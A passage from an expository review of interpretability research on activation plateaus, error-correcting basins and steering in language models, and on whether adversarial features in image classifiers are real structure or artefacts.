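where $f_i$ is a privileged direction and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. If the two pure directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, a mixture breaks it at the angle $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

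This equation describes a superellipse. When $p$ is 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and a mixture is as effective as a pure direction after allowing for the two sensitivities. As $p$ increases, the curve approaches a rectangle, and mixtures have to be larger to have the same effect. In the limit, each direction has its own threshold, and moving along the other direction does not help to reach it.

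An exponent of $p = 2$ limits the number of special directions, because the sum is then a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent axes as the activation has dimensions. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be special directions when $p = 2$. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent for six kinds of direction. The first three in the table are candidate features and the others are controls.

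| Kind of direction | How the researchers found it | Mean exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Averaged the differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| MELBO | Searched for directions with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| SAE | Took the most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
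| Principal components | Took the directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random difference | Averaged the differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | Drew directions with no preference | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The random-difference directions are the most useful control because they differ from the contrastive ones only in how the texts are paired. They have the covariance of real activations, which Gurnee's baseline lacked, but their exponent is still close to 2. The case for the MELBO directions is weaker because their interval almost includes 2 and overlaps the intervals of all three controls.

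The result for contrastive directions held in six models from different families, at other layers and with other measures of the response, with the mean exponent staying between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. Plateaus appeared in Gemma-2-9B, which is slightly puzzling because Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception among the models they examined.

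### A difference of a few per cent

The intervals show that the exponent is reliably above 2 for contrastive directions, but the practical difference is small. Suppose the model is equally sensitive to both directions, so that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, and mix them evenly, so that $\cos\varphi = \sin\varphi = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The equation gives

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}.$$

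The ratio is 1 when $p$ is 2, about 1.05 when $p$ is 2.3 (the median for contrastive directions), and about 1.12 when $p$ is 3, and it approaches 1.41 as $p$ goes to infinity. So if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, an even mixture breaks it at about 31.5° when $p$ is 2.3.

Differences in sensitivity between features can easily outweigh an effect this small. Suppose one feature has a weight $w$ of 4 and another has a weight of 1. At $p = 2.3$, a disturbance along an even mixture of the two gives a sum 2.25 times as large as a disturbance of the same size along the weaker feature, so the mixture breaks the plateau sooner than the weaker feature does. Even if this account of the response were exactly right, a researcher could not find the features simply by listing the directions to which the model is most sensitive.

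Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because their candidates only approximate the model's features. They tested this on a toy network whose features they knew. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 possible features, only two of which are active at a time. For the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

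In one toy example, disturbances along two pure features broke the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3, those along an even mixture of the two at 4.70, and those in random directions at 5.93. The disturbance had to be about 12% larger along the mixture than along the pure features, as expected for an exponent of 3.

The toy network shows that the method can detect this kind of error correction. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the network's activation function, $\tanh^3$, almost completely flattens small inputs. The designers therefore built in the suppression of weak signals that the researchers hoped to find in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the particular values.

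### Robust states and sensitive features

These results reverse the usual inference from robustness to meaning. The model tolerates disturbances to a real activation that it does not tolerate around a random vector, so robustness identifies a state that the model can produce from real text. Within that activation, the candidate features are the directions in which the model stops tolerating disturbances soonest, once we allow for each direction's own sensitivity. A researcher who kept only the directions in which disturbances have the least effect would tend to discard the features and keep directions that the model ignores.

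The reversal does not depend on plateaus being a form of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect some other kind of learned robustness, but point out that the model would still respond differently to the candidate directions than to the controls.

Another of their alternative explanations is a bigger problem for the idea that features are directions. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may pull disturbed activations back to that surface. This could produce plateaus even without a fixed list of feature directions. Moving an activation along a contrastive direction might have more effect simply because it leads to another part of the surface.

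A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments that they have not reported in detail, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent, and found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

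### Building an activation from features

If a real activation is just a sum of features, adding features together should produce a realistic one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in two ways in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. In the simpler version, they replaced each active SAE feature of a real activation with another that was active about equally often. In the more careful version, they also matched how strongly each feature's direction overlapped with that of the most active feature.

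They first moved real activations towards these artificial ones, and towards other real activations and random vectors for comparison, and recorded the step at which the model's final state changed fastest. On average this was step 41 for real targets, 43 for the careful artificial ones, 50 for the simple artificial ones and 52 for random vectors. They computed all four directions by subtracting the starting activation from the target, so the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified is less likely to explain the differences. Some of the gap between the two artificial kinds arose because the simple ones were further from the starting activation.

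When Giglemiani and colleagues started the perturbations from the artificial activations instead, neither kind had plateaus as flat as those around real activations. Combining the right features in roughly the right arrangement was therefore enough to produce a direction to which the model is sensitive, but not an activation as robust as a real one. Either real activations combine features in ways that the matching did not capture, or the SAE's features leave out something that the plateau depends on.

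### Attracting basins

Heimersheim co-wrote all the plateau studies described so far, and they share many methods, so they do not provide the independent agreement that Wimsatt asks for. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide a partly independent test using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated activations all the way round a circle, passed every point on it through one or more layers, and measured two things:

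- Growth is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector.
- Speed is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. Low speed means that the layers bring neighbouring points closer together relative to other parts of the circle.

Real activations lie in a region of low growth, often on a small peak in the middle of it. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance lay in the same region but without a clear peak, and many of them shrank as they passed through a layer. At many layers, growth alone was enough to tell the two kinds apart. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen real activation grew more than a randomly chosen artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. Near the end of Llama and Qwen, this happened only about half the time.

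The speed measurements are much like the results of Janiak and colleagues. On a circle through two real activations, each activation lies in a basin of low speed, with a barrier of high speed between them. Two artificial activations usually share one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost as well as growth did at the best layers. In many of these experiments, the researchers removed the rest of the text to limit the influence of attention, which makes the conditions less natural than when a model processes ordinary text.

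As artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves the activations towards more natural regions of activation space. But an artificial activation never encoded a text, so the model had no earlier content to restore. If later layers can turn a random vector into a state that looks natural, such a state is poor evidence that the original vector represented anything.

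### Steering from one basin to another

Researchers often steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations. Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. They tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. The model's activations lay in one basin when it explained why the sky is blue and in another when it refused a request about poisoning someone. Moving only the activations for the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The activations for the following tokens then fell in the refusal basin without being moved, which shows that a stable state can be the wrong one for the question.

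A larger experiment used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. The usual method multiplies the vector by the same strength for every activation. Finlayson and colleagues instead chose the strength for each activation that would move it to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. They tested both methods on 10,000 tokens of non-Wikipedia English web text that they had not used for tuning.

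| Method | Most likely next token was Chinese | Most likely next token was in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, not tuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Strength chosen from the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, did not belong to a particular language. Compared with the tuned fixed strength, the basin method produced 19% fewer wrong-language tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, in relative terms. The gains were smaller on other Wikipedia text, where wrong-language tokens fell from 11.2% to 10.6%.

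This is better evidence than a map of the basins alone, because the researchers used the map to predict which strengths would work. It shows that the low-speed points contain useful information about the model's behaviour. It does not show that Llama represents Chinese as a basin, since the researchers supplied the Chinese direction themselves and then looked for basins along it. They also compared their method only with fixed strengths and the best possible choice, so another rule for adapting the strength to each token might do as well without using basins.

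### Recovery while the disturbance continues

Plateaus and basins describe what happens as an activation passes through the layers, but a model can also recover over the course of a long answer, because it reads the words it has already produced. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something while adding an unrelated SAE feature to the activations at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again, this time explaining probability.

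Such recoveries were rare. A second language model judged the answers and found that Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of them and gave a better answer as a result in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The judge counted only restarts that the model announced in words, so the study does not measure how often models drift back to the topic without saying so.

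Reading off-topic words is enough to make the model restart, so a restart doesn't require the model to detect a disturbance in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

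It is harder to explain why the answer improves after the restart, because the steering continued and should have tended to pull it off topic again. The researchers scored the continuation's relevance in 447 cases under three conditions, all with steering. It scored 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, such as the explicit statement that the earlier text was wrong, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates.

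This kind of recovery resembles the way one hemisphere of the premotor cortex in mice can restore the other, because in both cases an undisturbed source of information remained available. The researchers steered only the tokens that the model generated, so the model could still read the original question. The recovery shows that the model could use the question to correct its answer, but not that the boosted feature was meaningful.

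McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts and found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that did not. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. About three quarters of the restarts remained, so either other features also produce them or other parts of the model compensated.

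## Are features that tiny input changes can flip real structure or artefacts?

A search can find changes to an image that are too small to see but make a classifier fail. If these changes exploit accidents of training, they support the view that meaningful features are the ones that survive perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these changes instead alter features that people cannot see but that do predict what a photograph shows.

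### Useful and robustly useful features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\operatorname{E}\big[f(x)\,y\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

Here $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over the distribution of images and labels. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

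$$\operatorname{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; f(x + \delta)\,y\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but the worst change reverses the correlation.

If two linear features are equally correlated with the label, the one with the larger weight vector is more fragile. For a feature $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and label $y$, an adversary who may make changes of length up to $\epsilon$ can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose two features each have variance one and a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The worst change reduces the correlation to 0.4 if $\lVert w\rVert$ is 0.4, and to −0.4 if $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2. Images vary less in the direction of the larger $w$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2.5. The fragile feature is just as informative, but the classes are closer together along it,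 so a small change can make an image of one class resemble the other.

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, both features would count as robust. Whether a feature is classified as robust therefore depends on $\epsilon$, which researchers usually set according to what people can see. Ordinary training doesn't use this limit and reinforces any feature that predicts the label.

### A training set of robust features

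Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 1, such a change moves each value by less than 0.01. They first tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label:

1. They adversarially trained a network and recorded the activations $g(x)$ of its last layer before the output.
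2. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels to make $\lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the adjusted image.
3. They gave $x_r$ the label of $x$.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so features that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

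| How the network was trained | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Under changes up to 0.25 | Under changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust set made the new network much harder to fool, even without adversarial training, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. But it was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell by about ten points. That drop does not measure how much fragile features contribute to accuracy, because training on the control set also lowered accuracy by more than seven points.

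### Training on images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests directly whether fragile features predict labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, changed the image by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the result looks like an unaltered photograph with the wrong label. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

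When the target class was chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. In another version, each class was changed to the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". The new network then classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The result is hard to explain without useful fragile features because the targets are fixed. Every training image labelled "deer" looks like a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would label real cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. If the tiny changes exploited only flaws peculiar to the first network, they would not help the new network recognise real deer. The new network's success on the test images therefore suggests that the changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

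A control supports this reading. When the changes were made against an adversarially trained network, whose answers they rarely altered, the new network scored only 5.8% on the correct labels but 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to label cats as deer. When the changes were made against an ordinary network, the new network scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels. In that case it had mostly learned the invisible pattern, although the visible content also predicted the training labels.

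### Leaked information

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments. One concern was that a tiny input change can also slightly shift a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the change can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature's correlation with them starts at zero and the change raises it to 0.1, which a network could learn from. If the labels are swapped, the change only raises the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the opposite class from the label.

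In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the images with random targets, but only 6.81% with fixed targets. The 43.7% result with fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence for useful fragile features than the 63.3% result with random targets.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unaltered images with wrong labels. He trained a network briefly, relabelled the training images with its answers, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures recognised digits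 with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them is a form of distillation.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply, argues that the features that leak must be useful, because a network that had inherited only useless ones would fail on new images. This seems right, but the clothing experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise a class from pictures that contain no example of it, so we should be careful about saying that each altered cat contains a trace of a deer.

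### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

Distillation also fails to explain why some adversarial examples teach a new network nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same task, still give the correct answer. For an image with true class $y$ and target class $t$, his attack minimises

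$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $L$ is the loss. He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets, limiting the change to each colour value to 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the altered images, correct labels | Same network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
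| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His adversarial examples fool the original network almost every time, but they rarely fool another network and contain nothing that helps a new network classify ordinary photographs, so they are flaws of one classifier. Even with the standard attack, the new network in this version classified images by their visible content more often than by the fragile pattern, so whether a network relies more on the content or the pattern depends on the details of the attack.

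Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. He trained a network to distinguish black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust if he stopped training early, but after it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image.

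Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can be bugs, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and are not useful for training them, which fits their view that transfer happens when different networks learn the same fragile features. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. Some adversarial changes use patterns that predict labels and others do not. Checking whether a change also fools separately trained networks is a reasonable first test of which kind it is.

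Nakkiran calls the definition of a fragile feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. Suppose two corner pixels, $p$ and $q$, are always equal in ordinary images. Then $f + 100(p - q)$ matches a robust feature $f$ on every ordinary image, but a tiny change to one corner can reverse it. This new feature is useful only because it contains $f$, and the pixels that make it fragile carry no information. The experiment with fixed targets is better evidence than the definition, because an attack that changed only the corners would not have taught a new network to recognise deer.

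### Other ways of learning

A pattern that predicts labels might be useful only to networks that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning. They compare fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a classifier associates it with a class.

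Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of an image belong together, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four ratios.

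Supervised training had given similar accuracy on the two sets made by matching activations, but on CIFAR-10 the robust set scored 0.791 and the set built from an ordinary network's features scored 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for one way of learning. They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks that learn in different ways, even with the same architecture.

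The comparison is less fair than it looks. Images in the fragile set mostly resemble the random photographs from which the procedure started, so their visible content is unrelated to their labels, whereas in the robust set it fits them. A method that learns without labels is likely to capture visible content and lose faint patterns, so the low score may reflect what these methods discard rather than what the images contain. The backdoor comparison is also imperfect, because nobody planted the fragile features, and they predict labels on unaltered test images.

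Li and colleagues also trained networks on robust sets with all four methods, then attacked them with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. When the robust set came from a supervised network, the least robust of the four had an accuracy of 0.23% under attack, so features taken from a robust network need not make the next network robust.

### A theory of artefacts

The debate so far treats a fragile pattern as either signal or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) calls for a theory of artefacts, by which he means systematic patterns produced by the interaction between our instruments and the world. An artefact can carry real information and still mislead anyone who does not know where it came from.

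Buckner takes one example from signal processing. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The original signal contains no overshoot, yet the overshoot reliably marks where the jump is. Whether we count it as an error depends on what we want to know. Buckner suggests that it might help someone measuring the rhythm of a heartbeat but could cause serious mistakes for someone using the signal's voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

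Other patterns may be invisible to us without being artefacts. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. The contrasts are real, and we might need to know about them to explain the bird's success in courtship. Buckner thinks neural networks may similarly detect real patterns that humans cannot perceive, for example in how proteins fold.

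A feature can be both real structure and an artefact. Suppose most of the deer photographs in a dataset came from one model of camera, whose sensor leaves a faint trace. The trace would be a by-product of measurement, but also a real regularity that people cannot see. It would predict "deer" on test images from the same source and fail on photographs taken with another camera. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks trained on relabelled images on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, where they scored 44% with fixed targets and 55% with random ones. The features are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the original test set, but they could still be a quirk of the larger collection that both sets came from.

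Buckner proposes to tell real structure from artefacts by classifying fragile features and finding out which training choices produce each kind. For example, researchers traced the checkerboard patterns that spoiled early computer-generated images to a setting in one of the network's operations, and could then predict and reduce them. He also recommends checking whether a feature appears under many different methods, which is close to Wimsatt's test of agreement. The fragile features of image classifiers partly pass that test, since they recur across architectures but mostly fail to transfer across ways of learning. Buckner warns that we will not know which choices to vary until we know which choices produce which features.

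### Are only robust features meaningful?

The claim that only robust features are meaningful is roughly right for these classifiers if "meaningful" means that people can understand the feature. Even then, a visible feature need not be robust. A thin scratch on a photograph can be obvious, yet a small change to the pixels would erase it. If "meaningful" instead means that the network's behaviour depends on the feature, the claim is false, because altering fragile features changes an ordinary classifier's answers.

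We don't yet know whether fragile features track structure in the world. They predict labels well on unaltered photographs, which is good evidence that they are more than noise. But a feature that predicts "deer" might reflect how the pictures were collected rather than anything about deer. Testing whether the feature survives small changes to the pixels cannot settle this either, because accidental patterns in a dataset can also be large and visible. For example, if every deer in the dataset stood on grass, grass would be a very robust sign of a deer.

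Keeping only robust features can make an explanation of a model less faithful. Ilyas and colleagues warn that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on fragile features. Adversarial training reduces this conflict by discouraging the network from using such features, but a researcher who then explains the adversarially trained network is explaining a different classifier. In their experiment, that network classified 90.83% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.25% for the network trained normally.

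## Do networks trained against adversarial inputs represent images as people do?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier rely less on patterns that people cannot see. Early experiments made it look likely that the classifier relies instead on features closer to the ones people use. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared classifiers with and without adversarial training by drawing their gradients as images. The gradient has one number for each pixel, which measures how much the network's loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. An ordinary network's gradient looked like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient followed the edges of the object in the photograph. Researchers now call gradients that follow edges in this way perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped and rescaled the numbers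 before drawing them, and they regarded the experiments as exploratory.

They also made adversarial examples with much larger changes than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained against changes of length up to 0.314 and then allowed changes of up to 4.7. The altered images for an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for an adversarially trained network often looked like members of another class.

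### One strong signal and many weak ones

A toy task in the same paper helps explain why an ordinary gradient looks like noise. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak coordinates. Suppose there are 1,600 weak ones, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each has the label's sign only 54% of the time. But averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.025, so the average has the label's sign more than 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier can therefore do very well by spreading its weight over all the weak coordinates.

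If an adversary can move every coordinate by 0.2, the average shifts from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, so its sign is almost always wrong. The strong coordinate keeps its sign. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong coordinate and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

The gradient of a linear classifier is proportional to its weights. In this task, the ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over 1,600 coordinates, while the adversarially trained classifier's gradient lies entirely on one. That would explain why the second gradient makes a cleaner picture, but not why people should recognise what the picture shows, because nothing in the task makes the strong coordinate more meaningful to us than the weak ones.

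### Turning a representation back into an image

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the activation of the last layer before the output. To invert a target image's representation, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image over 10,000 steps to bring its activation as close as possible to the target's. Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of search to build their robust training set. Nothing in the search favoured natural-looking images, and Engstrom and colleagues wanted to see what it would produce.

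With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the starting image, whereas with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it looked like the target. The adversarially trained network also produced images that looked like the target when the search started from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary photographs (92.4% versus 98.0%, on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes) but far more accurate under attack (81.9% versus 4.7%).

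A representation contains far fewer numbers than an image, so in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, many different images must have nearly the same representation. The networks differ in which of these images gradient descent finds when it adjusts an image to match a target representation. Suppose one coordinate of an ordinary network's representation is $10f + v$, where $f$ is the strength of a faint pixel pattern and $v$ is the strength of a visible shape, and that raising either by 1 changes the pixels by the same amount. If the target is 10 higher, gradient descent finds the smallest change that reaches it, which raises $f$ by 0.99 and $v$ by only 0.10, so the shape hardly appears. If adversarial training reduces the weight on $f$ from 10 to 0.1, the smallest change raises $v$ by 9.9, and the shape becomes visible.

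In this example, the pixels have to change ten times as much for the second network. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar difference when they limited how much the image could change. They could closely match the target representation in the ordinary network with only small changes to the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, a close match required a limit much larger than the changes used in training.

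An ordinary network's representation may still contain information about visible content even if inversion fails. In the example, the coordinate depends on the shape in both networks, and the failure shows only that something other than the shape can produce the same value.

Engstrom and colleagues found the same contrast in single units of this layer. They altered images to make one unit as active as possible. In the adversarially trained network, this produced a recognisable pattern, such as stripes, whatever the starting image. The same pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In the ordinary network, the results mostly looked meaningless. Their evidence for these claims about appearance was a selection of pictures.

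### Asking people to match the images

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, inverted 100 images for each network, always starting from random noise, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the reconstructions. In one survey, workers chose whether a reconstruction looked more like the target or the starting noise. In the other, they matched each reconstruction to one of three targets, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Three workers completed each survey. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

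| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Workers chose the target over the noise | Workers matched the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Adversarial | 52.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 50.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| InceptionV3 | Adversarial | 51.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 48.4% | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 9.8% | 42.4% |
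| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| InceptionV3 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% | 33.8% |

Choosing between the target and noise is easy, because even a faint trace of the target should be enough. Matching is harder, and for ImageNet, Nanda and colleagues also ran a version with three similar photographs as the targets. Workers still matched 97% of the reconstructions from an adversarially trained ResNet50. With so few workers, small differences between networks mean little, but the gap between ordinary and adversarial training is very large.

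VGG16 is evidence against inferring human likeness from robustness. It withstood attacks almost as well as ResNet18, yet workers usually thought its reconstructions looked more like noise than like the target. Nanda and colleagues conclude that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help produce human-like representations, and VGG16 has none. But an adversarially trained VGG16 scored 95.5% in the same survey on ImageNet, so the lack of residual connections can't be the whole explanation.

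### Did the researchers build the likeness in?

Tsipras and colleagues explain the likeness by noting that they trained the network to ignore changes that they expected people to ignore. On this view, part of the resemblance comes from the researchers' choice of changes and tells us little about robustness in general.

This is probably true but incomplete, because the resemblance extends well beyond the changes used in training. Nobody trained the network to produce recognisable images from random noise. Learning to ignore changes that don't matter to people is also not enough to produce the resemblance. Nanda and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with random flips, colour shifts, greyscale and blur, which rarely stop a person from recognising an object, but the networks' reconstructions did not become more human-like. To judge the reconstructions, they replaced the workers with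 LPIPS, a program that uses an image network's activations to estimate how similar two images look to people. Random flips and blurs may do little to stop a network from using faint patterns, whereas an adversarial search finds those patterns and makes them unreliable.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look for an explanation in the structure of the data. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, which they model as a curved surface called the data manifold. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step off it leads to an image unlike those in the data. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{off}$ the part of it that points off the surface. A network with output $f$ is off-manifold robust at an image $x$ if this ratio is small:

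$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{E}\big[(f(x + u_{off}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}.$$

For very small noise, the output changes by approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, averaging gives

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla f_{off} \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla f_{off}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Off-manifold robustness and a gradient that lies along the surface are therefore the same property. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, $\rho$ is 16/25, or 0.64. Reducing the second component to 1 lowers $\rho$ to 0.1, and the gradient then points mostly towards other plausible photographs.

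Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation for why adversarial training would reduce sensitivity mainly off the surface, even though its objective does not refer to the surface. They argue that a network must respond to differences between photographs to classify them, so reducing its sensitivity along the surface lowers accuracy, while reducing it off the surface does not. They do not prove this, but their experiments support it. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods at increasing strengths. At first, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At higher strengths, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

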